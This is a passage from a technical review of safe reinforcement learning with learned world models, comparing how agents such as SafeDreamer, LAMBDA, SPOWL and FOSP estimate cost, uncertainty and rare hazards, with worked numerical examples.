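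The results from familiar states are more convincing. The unfamiliar states were those with the most extreme disagreement, and extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, so disagreement was likely to decline somewhat even without an attractor. That effect cannot explain why disagreement stayed low in the rollouts from familiar states while their error grew.

A further test compared predicted and actual rewards from 1,000 starting states per run. The predictions were accurate when the model received a new image at every step, but systematically too high in pure imagination. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are also those where the trained policy does well. The experiment does not rule out another possible cause, that the policy learned to exploit the model's errors while training inside it. The researchers suspect that the drift comes from how these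 models learn their latent space. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it.

### What the drift implies for a cost penalty

The study measured reward, not cost, so its consequences for safety are an inference. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar corner slides into a hazard and spends eight of the next ten steps there. In the imagined rollout it returns to familiar, safe floor after two steps. With these invented numbers, the penalty misses most of the danger:

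| | Steps 1–2 | Steps 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Predicted cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement, summed over steps | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the estimate is 0.96. A weight of 8.4 would raise it above the true cost, because disagreement was high at the start. But a rollout can start on familiar floor and gradually become inaccurate, with a disagreement of only 0.02 at every step. An accurate rollout over the same floor has the same disagreement, so any weight adds the same penalty to both.

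This is consistent with the cost simulation lemma. With a valid error bound and the theoretical weight, the step that wrongly returns the robot to safe floor would receive a penalty large enough to cover all the steps after it. The much smaller weights used in practice work best if disagreement stays high for as long as the rollout is wrong, and in the RSSM rollouts it did not.

The drift could bias the predicted cost in either direction. If most of the stored data come from safe states, rollouts will tend to end in safe states and the agent will underestimate cost. Early in training, when the data contain many accidents, familiar states may be dangerous and the agent may overestimate cost.

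The agents discussed so far imagine fewer than 50 steps, so their predictions have less time to drift. LAMBDA imagines 15 steps at a time, and CAP plans 12 steps ahead. But LAMBDA's cost critic learns from these rollouts, so errors in them can also affect its long-run estimates. Berger and colleagues also did not test SWAG or an ensemble of complete RSSMs, whose members might drift to different places and so continue to disagree.

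There is also some evidence that disagreement helps image-based agents. In one ActSafe experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps on a goal task and then moved to a version with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without pessimism and the log barrier, it did not always stay safe after the move. As and colleagues call pessimism crucial for safety under such a change, but add that it sometimes reduced performance.

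### The Lucid World Model

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, cite the Biased Dreams study and argue that a prediction deserves no more trust than the steps that led to it. The transition network in their Lucid World Model produces a measure of uncertainty, called doubt, which the model carries through the rollout.

The method needs a latent state made of categorical variables, each of which takes one of K classes. For each class i the transition network outputs an amount of evidence eᵢ, which cannot be negative. If S is the total evidence and W a fixed constant, usually 2, then

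doubt u = W / (W + S)  and  probability of class i = (eᵢ + W/K) / (W + S)

With three classes and evidence of 6, 2 and 0, the doubt is 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. If a table used the number of visits n as evidence, the doubt would be 2/(2 + n), which is 1 for an action never tried, 0.2 after 8 visits and 0.02 after 98.

A neural network does not count visits, and it could output the same three probabilities with a total evidence of 198. Because fitting the data cannot determine S, Wen and colleagues add a training term that pushes all evidence toward zero. Only transitions in the data counteract this term, so evidence should remain high where the agent has experience and fall elsewhere. Estimating uncertainty this way requires no extra parameters or passes through the network.

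The trust in a rollout is the product of roughly 1 − u over its steps. Suppose an eight-step rollout has a doubt u of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and the minimum, 0.01, at the others. Its trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, then stays at 0.37 even though steps 5 to 8 look familiar. This addresses the problem with adding up disagreement, because returning to familiar states does not restore trust.

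### Comparison with 17 other measures

Wen and colleagues compared doubt with 17 other measures on four kinds of world model, using 11 of them in each of two tests. In one test they opened a sealed room in a maze after training. The score is the probability that a measure is higher for an image of the new room than for a familiar image, so 0.5 is guessing. In the other test they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. The score there, the lift, is the measure's value with random actions divided by its value with the true ones, so 1 means no response. These are some of the results for DreamerV3, a widely used RSSM agent:

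| Measure | Extra computation | New room | Lift, running cheetah | Lift, Crafter (a survival game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | None | 0.77 | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Entropy of the prediction | None | 0.31 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Disagreement of five latent predictors | 52–62% more parameters | 0.33 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Disagreement of three separately trained models | Three times the base | 0.21 | – | – |
| Disagreement of four snapshots from training | Four passes | – | 0.94 | 0.95 |

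Doubt scored highest for all four models in the maze and for all 16 combinations of model and task in the other test. Latent disagreement, the measure CAP uses, did worse than guessing on two of the four maze models. On another maze model it reached 0.83, compared with 0.96 for doubt.

The maze scores are easier to interpret than the lifts, because a lift can be close to 1 even when a measure separates true actions from random ones perfectly. For example, a measure that was always between 100 and 101 with true actions and between 104 and 105 with random ones would have a lift of only about 1.04. Doubt is not proportional to error. Over one training run, one-step error fell by a factor of 25 while doubt only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093. A penalty weight chosen early in that run would therefore be too high later.

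Neither test repeats the Biased Dreams experiment. The closer one ranks the steps of 15-step rollouts by trust and discards the least trusted fifth. When steps were ranked only against others at the same depth, discarding them removed 11.0% of the prediction error on average over ten runs, compared with 3.6% when ranking by entropy. The test did not include ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't show that trust is a better guide to accumulated error than the five predictors were.

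In another experiment, Wen and colleagues ran 40-step rollouts with random actions, and these moved far from the familiar latent states instead of returning to them. By the end, uncertainty in nine in ten rollouts was above the 95th percentile for familiar states. Berger and colleagues had let the trained policy choose the actions, which may explain the conflicting results, since a trained policy steers toward the situations it usually visits.

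### Which of the tests concern safety

In the first of three experiments involving physical failure or danger, doubt rose above an alarm level before each of 20 consecutive falls of the simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions gave no warning. Wen and colleagues do not report how often doubt exceeded this level without a fall.

The second is a single example from Crafter in which lava appeared in the real game but never in the imagined rollout. After six steps, trust in this rollout was 0.16, compared with a median of 0.42 for rollouts from calm scenes. Pessimistic cost estimation has to account for missing hazards like this one, but one example cannot show how reliably trust would reveal them.

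The third experiment tests whether acting on trust prevents harm. At each step in Crafter, the agent simulated eight futures and chose the best, giving less weight to less trusted rewards. Over 50 seeds, deaths fell about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps. The paper's better-known result is about efficiency, with the agent reaching a maze goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

None of the tests has a separate cost or a budget, and the method could not simply treat cost as it treats reward. Its planner multiplies each imagined reward by the trust in that step, so an untrusted reward counts for little. Multiplying costs in the same way would make uncertain dangers count for less. A pessimistic version, which Wen and colleagues do not propose, could replace the missing trust with the highest possible cost:

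Σₖ γᵏ ( Cₖ cₖ + (1 − Cₖ) c_max )

where Cₖ is the trust at step k. In the eight-step example, with no predicted cost, a highest cost of 1 and no discounting, this gives 3.6. Adding up the doubts gives only 0.86, because the last four steps contribute almost nothing. The drawback is that a rollout never regains trust. After a short uncertain stretch, this rule would keep charging for every later step, even when the robot really does return to familiar ground.

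## Safe agents built on Dreamer and similar world models

Many safe agents that learn from camera images use a single world model and do not measure its epistemic uncertainty. Most extend Dreamer, a family of agents that train their policies on imagined trajectories. Their developers try to lower the cost by improving the model, the critic or the training data.

### From Dreamer to a constrained agent

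Dreamer trains its policy much as LAMBDA does, but with one model and for reward alone. From each stored state it imagines 15 steps and calculates a target for the total future reward of every imagined state. It trains the reward critic V to predict these targets and adjusts the policy to raise them. Each target blends the predicted rewards with the critic's own predictions:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ ( (1 − w) V(sₜ₊₁) + w Rₜ₊₁ )

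At the last imagined step, the target is V. Before adding the critic's estimate, the target uses one predicted reward if w is 0 and all the imagined rewards if w is 1.

A safe version adds three parts. The world model also predicts the immediate cost, a cost critic learns the total future cost from the same kind of target, and a constraint keeps the predicted cost within a limit. LAMBDA added all three to the first version of Dreamer, along with its five sampled models. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, started from the third version, DreamerV3, and kept a single model. Their agent comes in three variants:

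| Variant | How it chooses actions | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP (online safety-reward planning) | Plans at every step | Predicted cost of the next 15 steps, scaled to a whole episode |
| OSRP-Lag | Plans at every step, with a Lagrange multiplier | The same scaled cost as a test, then the cost critic's estimate for ranking |
| BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) | Trains a policy in imagination | Predicted costs blended with the cost critic |

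### Planning with a scaled cost

OSRP uses the constrained cross-entropy method of Wen and Topcu. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions in each of six rounds, which makes 45,000 imagined steps per decision. The reward estimate includes the reward critic, so the planner can value rewards beyond its horizon. The cost estimate leaves the cost critic out:

scaled cost = (L / H) Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ)

Here H is the horizon of 15 steps and L is the length of an episode. Huang and colleagues chose this estimate to avoid errors of the cost critic. Three invented cases show the difference, with L = 1,000, γ = 0.997, w = 0.95 and a limit of 2:

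| Case | Scaled cost | Estimate with the cost critic |
|---|---|---|
| No danger, but the critic wrongly predicts a cost of 3 everywhere | 0 | 2.9 |
| One unsafe step now and none later | 67 | 1 |
| A dead end just beyond the horizon, where the critic rightly predicts 40 | 0 | 39 |

In the first case, the critic's error would exclude a safe plan. In the second, the scaled cost is far too high, because the scaling extends the cost rate of the next 15 steps to the rest of the episode. A plan passes only if its predicted costs add up to less than 0.03, so in practice a single predicted unsafe step makes it fail. In the third case, the planner drives into the dead end.

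The limit is 2 instead of 0 because a trained cost model outputs a small positive number even in a completely safe state, so no plan would pass a limit of 0. The higher limit allows for model error, but it does the opposite of pessimism because it permits small predicted costs instead of adding to them. In tasks with sensor readings instead of images, the agent calculates the cost from the reconstructed readings, and the limit is 0.

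OSRP-Lag addresses the third case. Among the plans that pass the scaled test, it prefers the one with the highest predicted reward minus λ times the critic's cost estimate. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a long-run cost of 30, and another has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. With λ = 0 the first plan wins. With λ = 0.1 the scores are 7 and 7.5, and the second wins. The multiplier responds to the real cost of each episode through the controller of Stooke and colleagues. It can never exceed 0.1, so a large enough gain in reward still outweighs a danger beyond the horizon. (The printed update adds each rise in cost to the controller's running sum, where the original adds the gap to the budget. This is presumably a mistake, since the sum could then never fall.)

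### Training the policy in the background

Planning at every step is slow, so BSRP-Lag trains a policy in imagination and uses it directly. It enforces the cost limit with the same augmented Lagrangian as LAMBDA. It estimates cost by blending 15 predicted costs with the cost critic's estimate, using the same formula as for reward.

To bring the cost close to zero, Huang and colleagues add up the cost estimates of the 15 imagined states instead of averaging them. If every state has an estimated future cost of 0.5, the average is within the limit of 2, but the sum of 7.5 is not. This makes the agent more cautious by a factor of 15 everywhere, including in areas it already knows well.

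None of SafeDreamer's three variants includes epistemic uncertainty in its cost estimate. SafeDreamer trains one world model and one cost critic, with no ensemble, sampled weights or uncertainty penalty.

Two of its ablations concern the quality of the world model. On PointGoal1, without the reconstruction loss, which trains the model to reproduce the images, the reward rose more slowly and the cost failed to fall. On PointGoal2, a larger stochastic latent state z led to a larger drop in cost. Huang and colleagues conclude that a world model that predicts safety-related states accurately is more likely to lead to zero cost.

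The ablations are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure the agent's cost rather than the error in its cost predictions. Reconstruction is also one of Dreamer's main training signals, so removing it weakens everything the agent learns, as the slower rise in reward suggests.

### Using the model only to infer the state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, an agent that trains a latent model to predict the next image, reward and cost. The agent uses this model only to infer the latent states behind stored images, not to imagine trajectories. A reward critic and a cost critic learn from real transitions between these states. The policy maximises the predicted reward, plus a bonus for varied actions, minus a Lagrange multiplier times the predicted cost.

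Safe SLAC imagines no steps, so its errors cannot build up over a rollout, but it also cannot test an action in the model before taking it in the real environment. It samples the latent state at random, so its cost estimate averages over what the camera may have missed. The estimate includes no adjustment for missing training data.

Hogewind and colleagues object that LAMBDA has to simulate many trajectories and that its pessimism leaves part of the cost budget unused, so a less cautious agent might earn more reward. The objection to its pessimism is plausible, but LAMBDA generally earned less reward when As and colleagues averaged its five models, perhaps because averaging removed its optimism about reward as well as its pessimism about cost.

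### Offline data and fine-tuning

A robot can avoid some accidents if it learns from existing data before it starts to act. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) extends SafeDreamer to do this. It trains the world model and a policy on a fixed dataset, then continues training in the real environment.

In the offline phase, a network estimates the probability u that the current policy will break the constraint at some point after a given state. The policy maximises

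(1 − u) × predicted reward − u × predicted cost

If a state has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 4, this is 8.6 for u = 0.1 and −2.6 for u = 0.9. The agent therefore pursues reward where a violation is unlikely and tries to reach safer states elsewhere. A further constraint keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. Like an uncertainty penalty, it discourages actions for which there are no data, but it does not change the cost estimate. Cao and colleagues drop this constraint during fine-tuning.

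For fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. At every step, both policies propose an action, which scores higher if its predicted reward is high and its predicted cost is low. The agent then picks one at random, with the higher-scoring action more likely. If the scores are 0.4 and 0.3 and the temperature, which controls the randomness, is 0.1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. SOOPER also combines a known policy with a new one, but it switches from one to the other based on a pessimistic cost estimate. FOSP's scores come from ordinary critics, so a danger the critics miss does not lower an action's score.

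In an ablation on PointGoal2, Cao and colleagues varied the proportion of safe and unsafe data. Mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that earned high rewards but often broke the constraint, while mostly unsafe data produced one that hardly explored. They attribute both results to the dynamics model predicting costs badly when the data are unbalanced. The first result is more worrying for real robots, because their operators will have few recordings of accidents.

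They also tested a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. In three tasks with obstacles or targets that were not in the dataset, with 20 trials each, the offline policy broke the constraint in 50%, 50% and 60% of trials. The rates were 40%, 45% and 40% during fine-tuning, and 20%, 30% and 20% afterwards. Fine-tuning on a few trials clearly helped, but the arm collided in many of those trials. They did not test a version with an uncertainty penalty, which might have detected that the new obstacles were unfamiliar.

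### Extra information during training

A simulator records the true position of every object, even those the robot's camera cannot see. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this privileged information only during training. It trains two world models, one on images and one on the simulator's state. At each step, the policy picks an action from the image model's latent state alone, both models predict what follows, and the critics take both latent states as input. An additional loss moves the image model's latent state closer to one inferred from the image and the simulator's state together. After training, the robot needs only the image model and the policy.

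PIGDreamer does not compare the predictions of its two models, as an ensemble method would. Any difference between them would partly reflect information missing from the camera images, and more data would not remove that part. PIGDreamer again handles the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian and adds no epistemic penalty.

*PIGDreamer* includes a theorem meant to show that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. The proof compares the highest total that an agent can achieve when it sees the true state with the highest it can achieve when it does not, and the first is always at least as high. This is correct for reward, but the proof uses the same formula for cost. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, it then describes an agent that tries to incur as much cost as possible.

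Suppose a hazard blocks one of two corridors with equal probability, and a robot's camera does not show which. Entering the blocked corridor incurs a cost of 1. A robot that relies on the camera has an expected cost of 0.5, whichever corridor it takes. A robot that sees the hazard would take the other corridor, at a cost of 0. The estimate of 0.5 is correct for the robot with the camera, so partial observation alone does not make it underestimate the risk, although a learned model can still estimate the 50% probability incorrectly.

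Privileged information helped in the experiments, mostly through the latent state, but it did not help on some tasks. Without the loss that aligns the two states, the agent was only slightly better than one with no privileged information, even though its critics still received that information. The full method took 28% longer to train than SafeDreamer.

### Several cost models and critics

Of the agents in this group, only SPOWL puts some epistemic uncertainty into the cost estimate. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, built it on TD-MPC2, a planning agent whose latent model does not reconstruct observations. SPOWL learns from sensor readings, not images. It has one dynamics model but an ensemble of cost models and another of five cost critics. For a plan of three steps, the estimate is

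Σₜ γᵗ ( highest predicted cost of the step ) + γ³ ( average prediction of the critics )

The agent is therefore pessimistic about the immediate cost, but not about where it will end up or what happens after the third step.

Latyshev and colleagues tested how pessimistic the critics' training targets should be. Using the average of the ensemble's predictions worked best. Using the highest prediction made the estimates too high and the agent performed worse, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations. A small excess in a target accumulates because each target includes the estimate for the next state. If the highest prediction is always 0.1 above the average and γ = 0.99, the estimates settle about 10 too high.

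Training the critics on averages and using the highest prediction only in the policy's penalty gave a different result. This was safer overall than using the average in the penalty, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced the reward without making the agent safer. SPOWL therefore uses the average in the penalty as well.

SPOWL also requires each plan to match or beat the average plan of the current policy on both reward and cost. If the policy's plans average a reward of 10 and a cost of 6, a plan with a reward of 12 and a cost of 5 passes. SPOWL does not use a fixed cost limit for plans because the policy is unsafe early in training, so the critics predict high costs, no plan would pass and the agent would stop exploring. The rule keeps planning from doing worse than the policy, but only the training of the policy enforces a cost budget, with a limit of 0.1. Similarly, the robot carries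 out the planned action only if the critics rate it at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost.

In one ablation, adding a decoder that reconstructs the observations did not make SPOWL safer, and it lowered the reward. This seems to contradict SafeDreamer, but SPOWL's latent state is already trained on rewards, costs and long-run values, and its sensor readings list nearby objects directly. Dreamer has to identify hazards in an image, and it learns to represent them through reconstruction.

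### A video model for robot arms

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot commands. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method for making them safer inside a world model that predicts video. The world model generates eight frames at a time. One network scores each frame for success, and another predicts the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle at each step.

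The second network uses the proposed actions and the latent state before the eight new frames, but not the frames themselves. Errors within the current chunk therefore cannot affect it, although errors from earlier chunks can. When the developers added the predicted future states, there were negligible changes on the one task they tested: safe success went from 48% to 50% and overall success from 60% to 58%.

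The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. This is stricter than an average over the whole trajectory because it counts only the riskiest steps. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because a contact probability of 50% could mean that the outcome is random or that the network has never seen such an object. It is also not an expected total cost. A trajectory with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit.

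The training algorithm, GRPO, compares 16 imagined trajectories from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. A Lagrange multiplier weights the cost. The multiplier changes slowly, falling by at most 0.01 per update, and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so its starting value matters a great deal. Safe success was 38% when it started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo completed 53% of episodes without a collision, compared with 45% for the best alternative. When the obstacles stood in new places along the path, both methods completed just under 50% without a collision. On real robot arms, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 70% of 50 trials, compared with 36% for the next best method.

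### A better model or a more pessimistic one

The cost simulation lemma supports the case for better models, because the penalty a step needs is proportional to the model's error there, and a perfect model needs none. SafeDreamer is the main evidence that this can work in practice. With a policy trained in imagination, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at a 94% lower cost, under the same cost limit of 2. But SafeDreamer also used a newer version of Dreamer, and Huang and colleagues did not test it with an uncertainty penalty, so the comparison does not show that pessimism was unnecessary. Another reason to favour better models is that disagreement can be a poor guide to error in latent rollouts, as Berger and colleagues found, so a penalty based on it may reduce reward without adding much safety.

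By the same lemma, with SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, guaranteeing that the predicted total cost is within 2 of the true one requires the model to misplace less than 0.002% of the probability at every step. The earlier example of the robot stuck in a hazard reaches this bound, so the strict requirement isn't just due to a loose proof. Most policies are less sensitive to model error, but identifying them requires knowing the true dynamics.

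Training also improves accuracy on average, but safety may depend on a small detail. A distant hazard that covers 4 × 4 pixels affects 48 of the 12,288 numbers in an image, so leaving it out increases the reconstruction error only slightly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, partly because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A more accurate model makes fewer such errors, but optimisation can still exploit those that remain.

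A planner can be unsafe even with an exact model. Huang and colleagues also ran a planner that used the simulator as its model, with a horizon of 15 steps and no cost critic. It had trouble staying safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move. It needed to look further ahead, and pessimism about the dynamics would not have helped, because an exact model has no epistemic uncertainty.

The strongest reason to keep some pessimism is that a world model needs data to be accurate. SafeDreamer's main comparison took place after two million training steps, when the agent had met every kind of hazard in the task many times, so an epistemic penalty would have been small anyway. The penalty matters more early in training and when something changes, as when FOSP's robot arm faced unfamiliar obstacles. In the ActSafe experiment that changed a robot's gearing and damping, the agent that lacked both pessimism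 and the log barrier did not always stay safe.

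## Learning to predict rare costs

A world model learns to predict cost from examples of unsafe steps, which are usually scarce. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA's cost rate over training was 0.034, so 3.4% of its steps carried a cost. A cost model that always predicts zero would be right on the other 96.6%, but its recall would be zero, meaning it would identify none of the unsafe steps and be useless for avoiding hazards. LAMBDA's final policy had a cost of 11.2 per 1,000 steps, so always predicting zero would be right 98.9% of the time on data from that policy.

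Rewards can be rare too, but as the agent improves, successes become more common and accidents become rarer. *SafeDojo* weights its success classifier because few video frames show a success, and *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports a shortage of both successful and failed episodes in training. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, warn that a safety predictor trained on increasingly safe data can forget earlier kinds of failure. An all-or-nothing cost makes learning even harder because it gives no signal for a near miss. A robot that passes one centimetre from a vase incurs the same zero cost as one that passes a metre away.

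### Giving unsafe steps more weight

LAMBDA's cost model is a binary classifier, since the designers knew that each step costs either 0 or 1. As and colleagues give unsafe steps more weight in its training loss because the data become less balanced over time. If an unsafe step counts w times as much as a safe one, and the true risk of a step is q, the prediction that minimises the usual classification loss is

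p = w q / (w q + 1 − q)

With 3.4% unsafe steps, a weight of 28 makes the two classes count about equally:

| True risk of the step | Prediction without weighting | Prediction with w = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

With weighting, a classifier that raises an alarm when its output exceeds 50% does so once the true risk exceeds 3.4%, so it misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. The weighted outputs are no longer probabilities. An episode of 1,000 steps with a 1% risk each has an expected cost of 10, but adding up the weighted predictions gives 220. The agent can recover the true risk by inverting the formula. Otherwise, the cost estimate stays too high even with unlimited data, so weighting cannot replace an epistemic penalty. As and colleagues do not list the weight they used or test its effect.

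*Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) measures the trade-off between missing unsafe samples and mislabelling safe ones, using 5,792 labelled samples. Raising the penalty for calling an unsafe sample safe steadily reduced such errors, and recall was 100% at penalties of 6.92 and above, but more safe samples were labelled unsafe. Recall was measured on the training samples, so it could be lower on new data.

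*Language-conditioned world model* uses a milder scheme that weights each class of episode by the inverse square root of its frequency. With 900 successful and 100 failed episodes, a failure counts three times as much as a success, instead of nine times as it would with inverse-frequency weights. The weight applies to the world model's whole prediction loss, so the model also learns more about how states change before a failure.

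SafeDreamer has a separate coefficient for the cost loss, but it does not correct the imbalance because it multiplies the loss on safe and unsafe steps equally, leaving the best prediction at p = q. A higher value could still make the latent state keep more information about hazards and less about other details in the image. Huang and colleagues set it to 1, the same as the coefficients for images and rewards.

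They also found that sparse costs make the cost critic hard to train. Their critic predicts a distribution over bins on a compressed scale, where a total cost x becomes ln(1 + x). A total of 100 becomes 4.6, so a few high-cost episodes disrupt training less.

### Replaying and relabelling accidents

The agent can also replay unsafe steps more often. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe data in separate buffers and draw a fixed proportion of every training batch from each, much as Liu and colleagues did in their planner. The unsafe buffer keeps old failures after the policy has stopped producing them. Oversampling shifts the predictions in the same way as weighting, and it doesn't make the unsafe data more varied. If the buffer holds 20 unsafe steps and each batch contains 32 unsafe samples, each step appears 1.6 times per batch on average. The network can then memorise the steps without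 learning what makes them dangerous.

Ju and colleagues get more unsafe examples from each fall by labeling states according to whether a four-legged robot falls within the next H steps, and they train a critic to predict that label. With H = 20, a single fall marks about 20 states as unsafe. States further from the fall get less weight because it is less certain that the robot was already in trouble. In their experiments, longer horizons helped with delayed failures but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

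*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) also trains its cost model on a buffer balanced between safe and unsafe states. The agent has one policy that sets subgoals and another that moves toward them, and the cost model predicts how likely each subgoal is to be safe. Balanced data do not guarantee high recall, and low recall can make a dangerous route look acceptable. For example, with 25% recall and no false alarms, a route with 80 unsafe steps would have a predicted cost of 20, which is within a budget of 25.

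### Spreading one stop signal over an episode

Sometimes the only label is that a supervisor stopped the episode. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, turn this signal into a cost for every step. They train a sequence model to predict, from the episode so far, whether it will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction, and the last step also receives whatever is needed to make the total correct. Here is an invented episode that a supervisor stops at step 5:

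| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted total cost | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Redistributed cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Step 3 gets most of the cost before the stop, perhaps because the car changed lanes into a small gap there. A step that makes a stop less likely gets a negative cost.

The costs add up to 1 in both versions. Gelo and colleagues prove that, because the totals match, the same policies are feasible and the same policy is best, however inaccurate the sequence model is. Their proof equates undiscounted totals, but their CMDP discounts costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 has a discounted value of 0.37 at step 100 and 0.61 at step 50, so moving costs earlier can make a feasible policy infeasible.

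The method reduced violations about fivefold in simulated highway driving and on a simulated robot arm. The comparison methods included the original stop signal and a classifier trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. On the highway, the reward did not differ significantly from that of an agent that ignored safety. The policies that produced the data also ignored safety, so the dataset contained many collisions. Redistribution helps the agent learn which situations lead to accidents, but it needs recorded accidents. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that it finds correlations rather than causes.

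### Two actions with a predicted cost of zero

Many agents respond to excess cost by raising a Lagrange multiplier, but this does not help if the cost model predicts no cost for a dangerous action. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, construct the simplest case. Each episode has one step, and the cost budget is zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The model predicts both rewards correctly but predicts zero cost for both actions because it has no data on the accident.

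The policy maximises predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. The safe action always scores 0, while the score of the unsafe action depends on the cost model:

| λ | Predicted cost 0 | Predicted cost 0.1 | Predicted cost 1 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 20 | 1 | −1 | −19 |

Every unsafe episode raises λ by the same amount. If the model predicts a cost of even 0.1, the policy switches to the safe action once λ exceeds 10. If it predicts zero, λ keeps rising and the policy never changes. Real cost feedback shows that something is wrong but gives the policy no information about which action is responsible.

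A multiplier updated from *predicted* cost, as in LAMBDA and one variant of SafeDreamer, would not rise, because the constraint would appear to be satisfied.

In most agents, the episode that raises λ also adds an unsafe example to the training data, so further training can eventually correct the cost model. The failure persists if the few unsafe examples continue to have too little effect on the classifier, if the latent state leaves out the hazard, or if the agent receives only the total cost of the episode. The feedback worked as intended where the cost predictions were accurate. When Shmueli and Shperberg trained a simulated running robot with a cost budget of 25, λ rose to 0.64 while the cost was over budget and declined after the cost fell below it.

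### The safety margin and recall

The same paper gives an exact formula for the gap between real and imagined cost over a rollout of H steps:

real cost − imagined cost = Σₜ γᵗ ( B_c(t) + γ B_V(t) )

B_c is the average amount by which the true cost of a step exceeds the predicted cost. B_V is the average error that a wrong prediction of the next state causes in the estimate of later cost. Both averages are over the situations that the real system visits under the policy, so the agent has to run the policy to measure them. The cost simulation lemma instead averages over modelled trajectories, which lets an agent evaluate the lemma's penalty before acting.

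If B_c is never larger in size than ε_c, and the average total variation distance between the true and predicted next states is never above ε_P, the gap is at most

Δ = ε_c Σₜ γᵗ + c_max ε_P Σₜ t γᵗ

where c_max is the range of possible costs per step. A policy whose imagined cost is at most b − Δ has a real cost of at most b. With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps, as in their experiments, the margin Δ is 13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P.

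For a cost model that outputs 0 or 1 and raises no false alarms, ε_c is the share of unsafe steps times the share of those that the model misses. Suppose that 3.4% of steps are unsafe and the dynamics are perfect. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to about 0.33 per 14 discounted steps, which compares with the margin as follows:

| Recall | ε_c | Margin Δ | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
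| 0% | 0.034 | 0.45 | 136% |
| 25% | 0.0255 | 0.33 | 102% |
| 90% | 0.0034 | 0.045 | 14% |

At a recall of 25%, the margin takes up the whole budget, so the theorem cannot certify any policy. The relevant recall is on the states that the new policy visits, where it can be much lower than on the stored data.

A model can have a small ε_c and still have low recall, because false alarms can cancel missed accidents in the average. A model that predicts a cost of 0.034 at every step has no average error here, but it gives every action the same immediate cost. In the paper's experiment on 8m, a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight soldiers, the cost counts lost soldiers. The average error of the cost predictions was below 1% of the real cost, but Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how many of the actual losses the model predicted. Indirect evidence suggests that the predictions were useful.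 When the policy update gave cost as much weight as reward, the average cost was 1.75, compared with 5.28 for a policy that ignored cost.

The theorem could not certify that policy anyway, because the margin is useless once ε_P exceeds 0.16 and the only available upper estimates were far above that. The imagined cost on 8m over 14 steps was a third too low, apparently mostly because of errors in the predicted dynamics.

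### Ensembles that agree on zero

An ensemble of cost models can fail in the same way. If the training data contains no accidents, every network can fit it perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere. If they all do, the mean and standard deviation of their predictions are both 0, so adding any multiple of the standard deviation to the mean still gives 0. Ju and colleagues instead average the highest cost predictions in the ensemble, but this average is also 0 when every member predicts 0.

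Disagreement between the networks may appear only after the first accident. Before then, when a warning would be most valuable, it can be close to zero. When each network trains on its own resampled data, a single recorded accident is missing from about 37% of the samples, so with five networks there is a 90% chance that at least one trains without it. The networks are then likely to disagree about similar situations, which makes the agent cautious there. After five similar accidents, fewer than 1% of samples contain none of them, and the disagreement largely disappears because the networks have learned the danger.

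A dynamics penalty would keep the robot out of an unvisited corner even if every cost model predicts zero cost there, but it would not keep the robot off a walkway reserved for people if the floor there is the same as everywhere else.

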